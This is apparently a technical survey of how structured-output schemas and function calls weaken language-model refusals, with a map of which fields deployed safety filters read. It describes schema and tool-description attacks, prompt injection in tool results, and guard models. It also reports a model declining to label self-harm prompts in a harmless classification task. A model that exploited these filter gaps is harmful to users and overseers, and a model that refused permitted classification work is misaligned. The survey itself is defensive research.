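Reasoning before answering did not reliably make the model safer. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning. On the human-written Chinese questions, reasoning lowered the forced-choice rate from 96.0% to 86.7%. In English it made little difference (98.3% with reasoning and 97.7% without). When the English prompt only listed the options, the model did much worse with reasoning (55.7%, compared with 23.0% without). These results come from one small model, and a larger one might use its reasoning better.

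### Training a model to refuse in the new format

If models refuse less because the format is unfamiliar, training them on examples in that format should help. Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had ignored the refusal option. They first trained it only on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals. The model then refused harmless multiple-choice questions too, so it had apparently learned to refuse based on the format instead of the content.

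The second attempt combined 210 harmful questions with 210 harmless ones in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 0.0%. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

This supports the chat-training explanation, since a few hundred examples fixed what Meta's original training had not. But it is only a pilot, and zero successes in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The test questions had the same format as the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also refuse in a JSON schema or a function call.

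The failed first attempt resembles a problem in ordinary safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated training responses into a stock refusal statement and the reasons for refusing. Training on the stock statements taught models to rely on superficial cues, so they refused harmless requests. Training on the reasons alone reduced these false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. For structured formats, this suggests that harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones, and that teaching models to put a fixed refusal phrase in every field may be a mistake.

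Chen and colleagues also propose that output formats include an option such as "unsafe", "refuse" or "escalate to human review". A company that has a model sort customer messages into "billing", "delivery" and "returns" could add "needs a person" as a fourth label. Such an option matters even more with constrained decoding, though an attacker who writes the schema can leave it out.

### Text that the caller forces

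Zhang and colleagues studied how the chance of refusal changes as a caller adds constraints. In a case study on Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from Microsoft, they calculated the probabilities of different five-token openings and sorted the openings into refusals, harmless text and harmful text.

| What the caller adds | Effect on the opening |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model refuses with a probability near 100% |
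| An affirmative prefix | Almost no change |
| JSON format | The probability of refusal falls by about half |
| Harmful text forced by the schema | Direct refusals vanish, but harmless text remains likely |
| The same schema and a system prompt | Harmful text becomes the most likely outcome |

Refusals dropped with JSON before the schema contained anything harmful, so text forced by the schema can't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a format outside the model's safety training, which would leave refusals less dominant. But the measurement covered only five tokens, which can end before a JSON object reaches its first text field. If the model declined in that field, the measurement would have missed it.

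The later rows fit the idea that a model tends to continue in the direction of the text it was forced to produce. Zhang and colleagues connect this to Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. But with the forced text alone, harmless continuations remained likely until the caller also added a system prompt. These results come from one model, and the affirmative prefix had much less effect on it than prefill had on other models.

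A test by Cisco points more strongly to forced text as the cause. Soon after OpenAI released Structured Outputs in August 2024, Cisco's researchers sent an unnamed OpenAI model requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 12.44% for ordinary API calls, 15.78% for function calling and 52.89% when the schema forced content into the response.

These rates correspond to 56, 71 and 238 successes out of 450 requests. Ordinary calls and function calling differ by only 15 requests, which could be due to chance. Function calling alone seems to have added little on that model, and forced content accounted for nearly all the increase. Even with forced content, the model refused 30.2% of requests, down from 59.6%.

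The result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that optional calls didn't weaken GPT-4o's refusals, but that finding didn't hold for the other two models they tested this way. Liu and colleagues also found a large effect of function calling in 2026, although their function had an argument specifically for harmful text. A function designed around a harmful argument may weaken refusals where an ordinary function call would not.

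### Format rules beside safety rules

Chat models give some parts of their context priority over others. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the system role has the highest priority and holds the safety policies and general settings, while the user's request has lower priority. Liu and colleagues found that when a caller added custom tools, the tool rules, including the required call format, went into the system role beside the safety policies.

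A caller who can't edit the provider's safety policies can still place text next to them by writing tool rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these rules as high-priority instructions, which compete with the safety rules. Their observation shows where the tool rules go, but not how much they influence the model there. A stronger test would be to move the same rules into the user's message and check whether refusals return.

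The observation also comes from only one model, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may not apply to proprietary systems. OpenAI and Anthropic put tool definitions into system-level text, but their models may give that text less authority than the provider's own rules.

Adding a safety instruction is a partial test of whether format rules compete with safety rules, because it should increase refusals if they do. The system prompt that protected GPT-4o in Chen and colleagues' study fits this prediction. With Liu and colleagues' guard prompt, the success rate of their attack fell to 0% on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was still 84% to 92% on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Where safety instructions did work, they may have helped by telling the model to look for harm, even if format rules had never overridden anything.

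Format rules may compete with refusal for the model's capacity as well as for priority. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that asking for JSON lowered accuracy in mathematical reasoning by 12.2 percentage points on GPT-4o, 28.0 on GPT-4o mini and 36.2 on Anthropic's Haiku. Asking for XML had similar effects. On a set of hard problems, a long JSON instruction in the prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 26 points. The API's own JSON mode lowered it by 9 points, though that drop was statistically uncertain.

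If checking a request for harm draws on the same capacity, refusal rates should drop more in weaker models under complicated format rules. The study didn't measure refusals, so this is a guess. It also wouldn't explain the strongest schema attacks, which succeeded at least as often on more capable models.

### A model that broke the format to decline

Models can also refuse when the prompt requests a format but no software enforces it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label each of 200 prompts by returning a JSON object with six fields, such as the topic and whether the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. A separate program then checked whether the output was valid.

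The model returned valid JSON for 192 of the 200 prompts (96%). The other eight outputs were refusals or messages of support, written as ordinary text. All eight were responses to the 22 prompts that the researchers had marked as harmful and about self-harm (36% of that group). The model labeled all 19 self-harm prompts that were harmless but likely to trigger a refusal.

The model's eight refusals are good evidence that merely asking for JSON doesn't remove its ability to refuse. With constrained decoding, the mask would have blocked all eight messages, and the model would have had to fill in the fields. That would arguably have been better here, because the task was only to classify the prompts and the labels would have done no harm. A model that is free to decline dangerous requests can also decline useful safety work. Lyu and Rahmani don't claim to know why the model declined.

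### Where providers put a refusal

A provider can let a model refuse without presenting the refusal as valid data. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, but they divide the cases differently.

| What happened | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | A separate refusal item or field with an explanation | Ordinary response text |
| A filter stopped the output | An incomplete response with the reason `content_filter` | The stop reason `refusal`, with the policy category |

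In OpenAI's Java library, *Class ResponseOutputRefusal* defines a refusal as its own type of output, which holds the model's explanation, so a program can check the type before it tries to read any data. The OpenAI reference lists `content_filter` separately, alongside reasons such as reaching the token limit.

According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, safety classifiers, rather than the model itself, return the `refusal` stop reason. The model's own refusals arrive as standard text, according to Anthropic's list of refusal types. A developer who checks only the stop reason will therefore catch the classifiers' blocks but can miss a refusal from Claude.

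In a streamed response, Anthropic sends the stop reason after the text. Its *Handle streaming refusals* shows a blocked response that already contains some words, which the application may have to remove.

### Software that ignores a refusal

The least harmful outcome is an error. If a program expects JSON and receives a sentence, the parser fails and the developer can investigate. A test in the source code of LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, checks that the library raises a dedicated error when OpenAI returns a refusal (the test is copied on Supermodel Tools). One of OpenAI's own examples stops if the response has no content, but it reports only that the JSON output is missing, so a refusal looks the same as other failures.

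A program that expects ordinary text may accept a refusal without raising an error. Anhaia's *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production* describes an application that ignored the stop reason, logged a refusal as a normal answer and showed it to the user. Logging refusals this way can make a service look more reliable than it is, and it hides the requests that someone should review.

Tools can affect how easily developers check for a refusal and how likely they are to forget. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, developers using the company's agent software once had to turn on partial streaming and search the events for a refusal. The software now includes the stop reason in the final result, so developers can detect a refusal with one comparison.

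A program that detects a refusal must then decide how to handle it. Anthropic says that retrying on another Claude model will usually produce a response, and it offers to do this automatically for most of its current models. Retrying helps when a classifier has blocked a harmless request. If the request is harmful, the outcome also depends on the fallback model's protections, so developers need to test the whole chain of models and keep a record of the original refusal.

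Silently replacing a refusal with a default value is more dangerous than recording it as a failure, as Lyu and Rahmani did with their eight refusals. Suppose a support service used the same model to find messages about self-harm and recorded "low risk" whenever the JSON was missing. If the model behaved as it did in their test, the service would mark about a third of the most serious messages as low risk, even though 96% of the model's outputs would still be valid.

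## Which fields deployed filters read

When a model fails to refuse, a safety classifier may still catch the harmful text, but only if the service passes that text to it. The table below compares the fields that deployed filters read, according to the documentation as of early December 2026.

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that hosts models from many companies. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains how to attach a guardrail, a set of filters chosen by the developer, to Bedrock's chat interface. Microsoft has different rules on its Azure cloud for models and for agents, programs in which a model uses tools over several steps. OpenAI can return moderation scores with each response, and Google's *Safety settings* describes adjustable filters for Gemini. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the input format for Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight classifier. agentgateway's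 *About guardrails* documents a gateway, software that passes requests between an application and model providers and can check them.

| Field | Bedrock Converse | Azure models | Azure agents (preview) | OpenAI moderation scores | Gemini safety settings | Llama Guard | agentgateway defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text | Yes | Latest user message | Yes | Yes | If turned on | Yes | Yes |
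| System prompt | Only if marked | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | If passed in | Yes |
| Tool definitions | No | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated | If passed in | Not stated |
| Schema for the reply | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated | If passed in | Not stated |
| Arguments | No | No separate check | If configured, for some tools | Yes | Not stated | If passed in | No, unless configured |
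| Tool results | No | No separate check | If configured, for some tools | Yes | Not stated | If passed in | Yes |
| Response text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If turned on | Yes | Yes, unless streamed |

"Not stated" means that the documentation doesn't mention the field, so the filter may or may not read it.

### Tool fields at Amazon and Microsoft

A guardrail attached to a Converse request evaluates prompts and response text, but not tool descriptions, tool schemas, the arguments the model writes or the results the application returns. According to AWS, these exclusions apply to every type of filter, from harmful-content classifiers to simple word lists.

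If a user asks an email assistant on Bedrock to send someone a threat, the guardrail reads the request and may block it. If it doesn't, the model writes the threat into the argument for the message body, which the guardrail doesn't read. The application sends the email and the model replies "Your message has been sent", which the guardrail reads and allows. The guardrail would also miss the function attack that Wu and colleagues tested in 2024, because that attack put the request in a function's description and the answer in an argument.

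AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a guardrail evaluates the system prompt. Its table of fields lists system prompts as evaluated, but the text says the guardrail ignores a system prompt unless the developer wraps it in a `guardContent` block. The table above follows AWS's text because it is more specific.

The same block can accidentally reduce coverage. Once a developer wraps any part of the messages in it, the guardrail reads only the wrapped parts, although AWS says some filters, such as word lists, may still read the rest. Developers can check coverage in the guardrail's trace, which reports how many characters it covered. In AWS's example, the guardrail covered 39 of 72 characters because the instruction "Only answer with a list of songs" was outside the block.

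Microsoft runs both the prompt and the completion through its classifiers on Azure. For the Chat Completions interface, however, it says the default check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm covers only the latest user message. Callers to that interface supply the earlier turns themselves, so they could put harmful text in them.

Microsoft lets developers apply filters at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool filters are in preview and work only for agents, so a developer who calls a model directly has no separate filter for function-call arguments. The output filter might still cover arguments, since a function call is part of what the model returns, but Microsoft defines output only as the final completion returned to the user.

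Even for agents, Microsoft supports the tool checks for only eight kinds of tool, including Azure Functions, web search through Bing and services with an OpenAPI description. The checks have no effect on any other tool, even if the developer has configured them, so they don't cover ordinary function calls that the developer's own program handles.

In Azure, an agent inherits its model's guardrail unless it has its own, which replaces the model's. Suppose a company's model deployment blocks violent content, and a team builds an agent on it with a guardrail that checks only user input and output for violence. Azure won't scan that agent's tool calls or tool results for violence.

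### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's moderation scores cover function-call arguments and tool outputs when these appear in the conversation, but not tool names, tool descriptions or either kind of schema. This is nearly the opposite of how Bedrock's guardrails cover tools.

This arrangement is better at catching harmful answers than harmful requests. If a caller hides a request in a tool description, the moderation model never reads it, but it does read the argument the main model writes in response. Reading the output also partly makes up for ignoring the reply schema, since the output includes the schema's fixed values.

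However, the scores don't block anything. The main model still generates its response, and the application has to check the scores before it shows the response or runs a function. A reply in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, confirms that a flagged input still reaches the model, and recommends OpenAI's separate moderation endpoint to developers who want to screen input first. That endpoint checks whatever the developer sends it, which could include a tool description.

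Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Google says the models are safe enough that most applications don't need them. Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on. When turned on, the adjustable filters can block the input or the response, but Google doesn't say whether "input" includes tool definitions or "response" includes arguments. Gemini's filter was inactive in the 2024 function attack, which suggested a gap, and it is therefore unclear whether that gap still exists.

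Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on that platform, also says the filters are off by default for these models. But its instructions for direct API requests label a medium threshold as the default. A developer who read only those instructions could wrongly believe a filter was running.

Google also sells Model Armor, a separate service that screens prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* doesn't cover function-call fields either, but it notes that the integration can't screen prompts or responses containing documents, such as PDFs.

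### Guard models and gateways

The fields Llama Guard reads depend on the developer, who assembles its input. Meta provides one format for judging a user's message and another for judging an agent's reply. The second must also include the user's message as context. Neither format has a separate place for a schema or a function-call argument, so a developer who wants to check one has to put it in a user or agent turn.

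Ready-made code may not pass function arguments to the classifier. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper that takes a user prompt and, optionally, an assistant response. If a developer passes only the assistant's text as the response, the function arguments go unchecked.

By default, agentgateway reads the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results in a request, and ordinary message text in a response. It doesn't read function-call arguments unless the developer changes the `scope` setting. The new value replaces the defaults, so a developer who lists only arguments stops the gateway from checking everything else. None of the four values that `scope` accepts covers tool definitions or reply schemas, which suggests that agentgateway can't check them.

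Agentgateway can pass text to several outside filters, including Bedrock's guardrails. According to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, request checks with these guardrails include tool results by default. The same guardrail skips tool results when a developer attaches it to Converse, but reads them when agentgateway sends them. Which fields a classifier reads therefore depends largely on the software that connects it to the model.

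### Why fields go unread

Most of these filters were first built to check conversations between a person and a model. When Microsoft announced a preview of checks on tool calls, it described its checks on inputs and outputs as the familiar foundation. Kong, another gateway company, still limits its Model Armor plugin to chat prompts and responses, according to its *AI GCP Model Armor*.

The layout of a response reinforces this, because Bedrock's Converse interface, like Anthropic's API, puts function arguments in separate blocks from text. A new kind of block goes unchecked until someone adds code to extract its contents and pass them to the filter.

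The classifiers may also have been trained on few examples of technical text. Microsoft trained and tested its main text classifiers in eight human languages. Meta's Llama Guard models cover some tool use. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes that version as optimized for search and code-interpreter calls, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists a category for code-interpreter abuse. These models may have had less training on arguments for other tools, such as an email body or a calendar entry.

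Delay is another reason to check fewer fields. Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that answers a question with one function call would need four checks, adding 200 to 400 milliseconds. With ten function calls in sequence, it would need 22 checks, adding 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

According to agentgateway, a simple pattern search takes under a millisecond, while an outside moderation service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, which explains how to check tool fields, suggests lighter checks on arguments than on user input. But a pattern search can't recognize harmful instructions unless they contain a pattern someone expected.

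False positives may also discourage developers from checking tool fields, though the providers don't give this as a reason. Technical text can contain alarming words with harmless meanings. For example, `kill` is a standard command for stopping a program, but a classifier trained on conversation might mistake it for a threat.

Such mistakes are more disruptive when a model is using tools. In a chat, the user sees an unnecessary apology and can rephrase the question. When an Azure agent's tool call triggers a blocking filter, the agent stops until the user sends another message, perhaps halfway through a long task. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging harmless text, an agent that went through 22 checks per task would stop unnecessarily in about 20% of tasks.

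agentgateway can replace sensitive text in an argument with a placeholder rather than blocking the call. It treats the whole argument string as one piece of text, so a pattern that matches across a quotation mark or a brace can leave invalid JSON. agentgateway therefore recommends masking tool results instead where possible.

### Unread, misjudged or read too late

If a filter never reads function-call arguments, a stricter threshold won't catch harmful text in them and will only increase false positives in the fields it does read. On Bedrock, a developer can check whether a guardrail reads tool results by adding an unusual, harmless word to its list of blocked words, then placing that word in a message and later in a tool result. If the guardrail blocks only the message, it isn't reading the tool result.

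Fields that a filter normally reads can go unread when the filter fails. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google Cloud skips the check and continues with the request. This keeps the application running, but a test run while Model Armor is working wouldn't reveal the gap. By default, agentgateway instead rejects the request when an outside filter fails. OpenAI can return an error in place of a moderation score, and the application then has to decide whether to proceed.

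A filter can also read harmful text and classify it as safe. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 read every schema but still missed almost all the attacks that split the harmful intent between the prompt and the schema. Extending filters to read schemas would therefore do little against such attacks.

A filter can read harmful content and still miss it if none of its categories apply. Azure's main harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a polite email that tricks someone into revealing a password may fit none of them. OpenAI's moderation model has a category for advice on illicit acts, but it can also flag a refusal for discussing the harmful subject.

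Different thresholds can lead to different decisions about the same text. The Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. On Google Cloud, the default method for Gemini requests uses both measures, so it could block a passage that scores low for probability but high for severity. Microsoft says its "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above, but also calls it the least restrictive setting. These descriptions conflict, because a filter that flags both mild and severe content blocks more than one that flags only severe content. Developers should test the setting before relying on it.

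Finally, a filter may read the right text and classify it correctly, but only after the user has received it. This usually happens with streaming, where the application shows a response as the model writes it. AWS offers a mode that sends the response while the guardrail is still checking it. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the model has finished the whole output. In both cases, a user can read harmful text before the filter flags it.

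agentgateway doesn't check streamed responses at all unless the developer turns this on. It then holds back text until it has 1,024 bytes, roughly 170 English words, checks that block and releases it. If a harmful passage begins in the third block, the gateway can stop that block, but the user already has the first 2,048 bytes. A request to mask text in a stream has no effect: the text passes through unchanged, with no error and no record of the match.

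These streaming checks also cover only ordinary message text. A developer who has configured agentgateway to read function-call arguments in non-streamed responses can't extend that setting to streamed ones. The filter could therefore miss a function call that it would have checked if the application hadn't requested streaming.

A moderation score can block a function call only if it arrives before the program acts on the call. If a program sends an email as soon as the arguments are complete, a score that arrives a moment later can't stop the email. OpenAI tells developers to review the scores before taking any further action, which means waiting for the complete output even if the application streams text to the user.

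## How deployers extend classification to schemas, arguments and results

A developer whose provider's filter skips function-call arguments can check them in the application's own code before the tool runs. An existing classifier may be enough for this. Most of the work is finding all the text, converting it into a form the classifier can read and deciding how to handle anything it flags.

### One function call from start to finish

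Suppose Ben is using an office assistant to plan a birthday lunch and mentions that he has ordered a three-layer cake. Later he asks the assistant to tell Leo that lunch is now at one on Thursday and to ask Leo to bring the big knife. The model calls a function named `send_invitation`. Its `to` argument is a list with one address, its `subject` is a string, and its `message` is an object containing a greeting and a list of two paragraphs.

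The checking code first collects every field in the request and response, not just a few known ones. It raises an error if it finds a block type it doesn't recognize, because otherwise it would miss text in any block type the provider adds later.

The code then turns the nested JSON into lines of text, keeping each field's name. Braces and quotation marks are of little use to a classifier, but a field's name can determine whether its value is harmful. For example, "4417" is harmless as an `invoice_number` but a leak as a `door_code`. Field names can also act as instructions to the model, as Le's tests with math problems showed.

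Some fields make sense only together. "Please bring the big knife" could worry a classifier that reads the second paragraph alone. The code therefore joins the paragraphs in order, puts them with the other arguments and adds what Ben wrote earlier. The classifier receives a record like this:

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| User, all recent messages | I've ordered a three-layer cake for Maria. Tell Leo that lunch is now at one on Thursday, and ask him to bring the big knife. |
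| Developer, tool definition | `send_invitation`: sends an invitation by email |
| Model, `to` | leo@example.com |
| Model, `subject` | Maria's birthday lunch |
| Model, `message` | Hi Leo, Lunch is now at one on Thursday. Please bring the big knife. |

With the fields joined, it is clear that the knife is for the cake. Joining fields also helps when each step in a list looks harmless but the whole list is harmful.

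The application holds the call until the classifier has finished, then sends the email if the call passes. The tool's result, perhaps a delivery notice, goes through the same steps before the model reads it, as does the model's final reply before Ben sees it.

If the classifier flags the call, the application can block it, ask the model for a revised call, or hold it for human review. A revision makes sense when a harmless task has picked up something harmful, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. Revisions and automatic retries are riskier when the user wants the harmful text.

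Tool definitions and schemas often stay the same for months, so a developer can check each one when it first appears and again only when its text changes. This saves time, but checking the schema alone can't reveal an intent that is clear only when the schema is read with the prompt, so the record for each call should still include the schema.

The tool should run on the same parsed object that the classifier checked, because JSON parsers can interpret unusual input differently. For example, if an object has two fields with the same name, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. If the check and the tool use different parsers, the tool could run on text that the classifier never checked.

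### Streams, encoded text and long arguments

A streamed function call arrives in fragments, and a fragment can end in the middle of a word. The tool can't run until its arguments are complete, so the application can collect the fragments and check the whole object before running the tool. The check itself is the only added delay.

Classification is harder when the application streams a JSON reply to the user field by field. The application needs a parser that accepts incomplete JSON and tracks which field is open. It can hold back each field until it closes, check it together with everything before it, and then display it. It can check and display a long text field a few sentences at a time.

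If the application checks a 1,000-token response every 100 tokens and rereads it from the start each time, the classifier reads 100 tokens, then 200, and so on, for a total of 5,500. Later text can change the meaning of earlier fields, so the complete object needs a final check before the application saves it or acts on it.

Parsing JSON undoes the format's own escape codes but leaves other encodings in place. In Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, "Birthday lunch" becomes "QmlydGhkYXkgbHVuY2g=". The checking code can try common decodings on strings that contain no ordinary words, then classify both the original and any readable result. It needs limits on how many layers it decodes and how large the result can be, because a small compressed file can expand enormously.

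No decoder covers every encoding, and Wu and colleagues warned that a model might interpret one that a filter can't. The application can also consider the field's purpose, since encoded data is normal in an attachment but not in a `subject`. If it can't make sense of a subject line, it can reject the call without knowing what the text means.

Classifiers also have a maximum input length. If the software silently cuts off the excess, a harmful passage at the end goes unread. The code should count tokens first and divide long text into overlapping pieces. If each piece holds W tokens and neighboring pieces share O tokens, a text of N tokens needs

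⌈(N − O) / (W − O)⌉ pieces.

A 10,000-token document needs four pieces if each holds 3,000 tokens and shares 500 with the next. Any passage of up to 500 tokens then appears whole in at least one piece. Each piece should also include the user's request and the field's name. The classifier can still miss content that is spread more widely, so some documents may be too long to check reliably. The application has to reject those or pass them to a person.

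### When the checker fails

A checker can time out, return an error or give an answer that the application can't parse. If the application treats these failures as passes, the service keeps running, but an attacker has a reason to make the checker fail. Treating them as blocks stops harmless work. At a million calls a day and a failure rate of 0.1%, the application would either let 1,000 calls through unchecked each day or block them.

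When a safety check fails to return a verdict, an application can respond differently depending on the tool. It can retry the check and then try a second classifier. If both fail, it might still allow a weather lookup whose only argument comes from a fixed list of cities, but hold an email. It should log failed checks separately from harmful verdicts, because the remedies are different.

### Amazon's checks on messages, arguments and results

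AWS describes how to add missing checks with Strands Agents, its software kit for building agents. The developer registers hooks, functions that Strands runs at set points. Each hook sends text to an existing Bedrock guardrail.

| When the hook runs | What the sample code checks | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts on a request | Text in the latest user message | A short notice replaces the conversation |
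| Before a tool runs | The tool's arguments | The hook cancels the call |
| After a tool runs | Text in the tool's result | An error message replaces the result |

This covers arguments and results that the same guardrail skips when a developer attaches it to Bedrock's Converse interface. However, the sample code reads an argument only if it is a string at the top level of the call. In Ben's invitation, it would check `subject` but skip `to`, which is a list, and `message`, which is an object containing the body of the email.

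The code also sends each string to the guardrail separately, without its field name, the other arguments or the user's request. A developer can fix both problems by flattening and joining the arguments first. The sample doesn't handle failed guardrail calls, so the developer has to add a rule for them.

A hook can apply to all tools or only to named ones. AWS suggests strict filtering for web search results and a different guardrail for customer records. If every hook applies only to named tools, a tool added later has no check on its arguments or results. A general hook, with stricter ones for particular tools, avoids this.

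AWS suggests pattern searches for some arguments, which suit a customer number but not the body of an email. It gives no detection or false-positive rates for the method.

### Guards that judge actions

AWS's hooks evaluate each text mostly on its own. Several research groups have instead built guards whose input includes the agent's earlier actions. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) tested a language model that reviews every call before it runs. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presented a trained guard called TS-Guard, released in January. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed in June with Tri-Guard, which can prompt an agent to revise its plan.

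| Checker | Designed to catch | Specially trained? | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful text | Yes | The developer decides |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues' guard | Harmful actions | No, a language model acts as judge | The run ends |
| TS-Guard | Harmful actions | Yes | The agent receives feedback |
| Tri-Guard | Harmful plans and actions | Yes | The agent revises its plan or refuses |

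A guard designed to catch harmful actions may not be good at catching harmful text, since an ordinary action, such as adding a calendar entry, can contain weapon instructions. The three guard studies tested guards mainly on harmful actions, though some of the test tasks, such as harassment and disinformation, also involve harmful text.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues give their guard the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's schema and notes on the tool's effects, but not the agent's reasoning. Errors, timeouts and invalid answers count as blocks. They tested the guard on a Qwen3-30B agent that used skills, which are reusable written instructions for common tasks.

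| Test | Harmful requests with an unsafe action, no guard | With guard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (multi-step tool use) | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer tasks) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| SafeAgentBench (simulated household) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |

The guard prevented about half to three-quarters of the unsafe runs and lowered performance on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 percentage points. Household tasks may be harder to judge because picking up a phone and opening a microwave are harmless until the agent puts the phone in the microwave. Ending the run at the first flag also means that every false positive stops the task, since the agent can't try a safer call.

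### TS-Guard's accuracy and cost

TS-Guard is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that reads the user's request, the earlier steps, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a prompt injection (an instruction an attacker has planted in text the agent reads), and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, each correct judgment earned a third of the reward.

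Mou and colleagues tested guards on individual steps from three sets of agent runs. In the table, controversial steps count as unsafe. The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy, recall and step counts they report.

| Source of the steps | Llama Guard 3 8B: unsafe steps caught | False-positive rate | TS-Guard: unsafe steps caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, with harmful user requests | 81% | 18% | 97% | 46% |
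| Agent Security Bench, with prompt injection | 15% | 8% | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo, with prompt injection | 22% | 4% | 89% | 7% |

Llama Guard did well only on AgentHarm, where the user's words reveal the harm. It missed most unsafe calls caused by prompt injection. TS-Guard caught nearly all of the unsafe steps but flagged almost half of the safe ones on AgentHarm. That set includes harmless tasks designed to resemble the harmful ones, so TS-Guard would probably flag a much smaller share of safe steps in ordinary traffic.

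The threshold for blocking also matters. TS-Guard rated many of AgentDojo's unsafe steps controversial, although AgentDojo has no steps with that label. If an application blocked only calls that TS-Guard rated unsafe, it would catch 53% of AgentDojo's unsafe steps instead of 89%.

Mou and colleagues also compared stopping an agent with giving it feedback. On AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent 56% of the time, and the agent completed 27% of its harmless tasks. When TS-Guard ran inside LlamaFirewall, which stops the agent after a flag, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and the agent completed 21% of its harmless tasks. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's analysis and could continue, attacks again succeeded about 1% of the time, but the agent completed 43% of its harmless tasks.

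The content of the feedback affected how often attacks succeeded. In tests on another agent, Qwen2.5-14B, attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guard, 26% when the agent received only the guard's safety rating, and 7% when it received the full analysis.

TS-Guard generates about 202 tokens per check and takes 1.36 seconds, compared with 8.75 seconds for AGrail, an earlier guard that runs on GPT-4o. Its feedback lengthened the agent's input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B, but the agents also finished in fewer steps, which offset some of the overhead.

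### A guard that asks for a revised call

Tri-Guard returns one of three decisions. "Proceed" runs the call, "refuse" makes the agent decline, and "update" sends the agent an explanation and has it write a new plan. The agent can revise up to three times. If the third revision doesn't pass, the run ends without another tool call.

Sun and colleagues built the training data from 5,288 agent tasks, with GPT-5.4 writing the explanations. They then trained a Qwen3.5-9B model on them. These are the average results on Agent Security Bench for agents based on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1:

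| Outcome | No guard | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B as guard | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the user's message succeeded | 79.9% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Agent completed the original task anyway | 15.4% | 26.3% | 64.5% |
| Attack in a tool result succeeded | 69.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Agent completed the original task anyway | 41.5% | 26.5% | 72.7% |

The untrained guard stopped more attacks, mainly by refusing whole tasks. Training made Tri-Guard more likely to preserve the harmless part of a task, which let a few more attacks through. A service that handles dangerous subjects might reasonably choose the stricter, untrained version.

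Both versions of the guard made the agent less useful on harmless requests. Sun and colleagues combine helpfulness and safety into one AgentHarm score, which implies that the Qwen3-32B agent earned about 86% of the available points on harmless tasks with no guard, 72% with Tri-Guard and 57% with the untrained guard.

The guard and agent rarely went through many rounds of revision. Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93.4% were settled at the next check and 2.5% reached the limit. But the delay was longer than TS-Guard's. The average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds.

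In the same tests, TS-Guard stopped attacks about as well as Tri-Guard, but agents using the ToolSafe system completed only 2% to 7% of their original tasks when the attack was in the user's message. Mou and colleagues had found that ToolSafe, their system, improved task completion. The two groups used different agents, attack wording and scoring, and each group's system did best in that group's own tests, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

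Long inputs are a practical problem for both guards. Tri-Guard accepts up to 16,384 tokens, and TS-Guard was trained on prompts of up to 4,096. A schema at OpenAI's 120,000-character limit holds roughly 30,000 tokens of English, too many for either guard even before the conversation is added.

### How much wider reading helps

Zhang and colleagues used AdvBench to measure how often three checkers detected attacks made through JSON schemas. The checkers read either the schema alone or the schema and the prompt.

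| Attack and text checked | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation API | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful schema, schema checked | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
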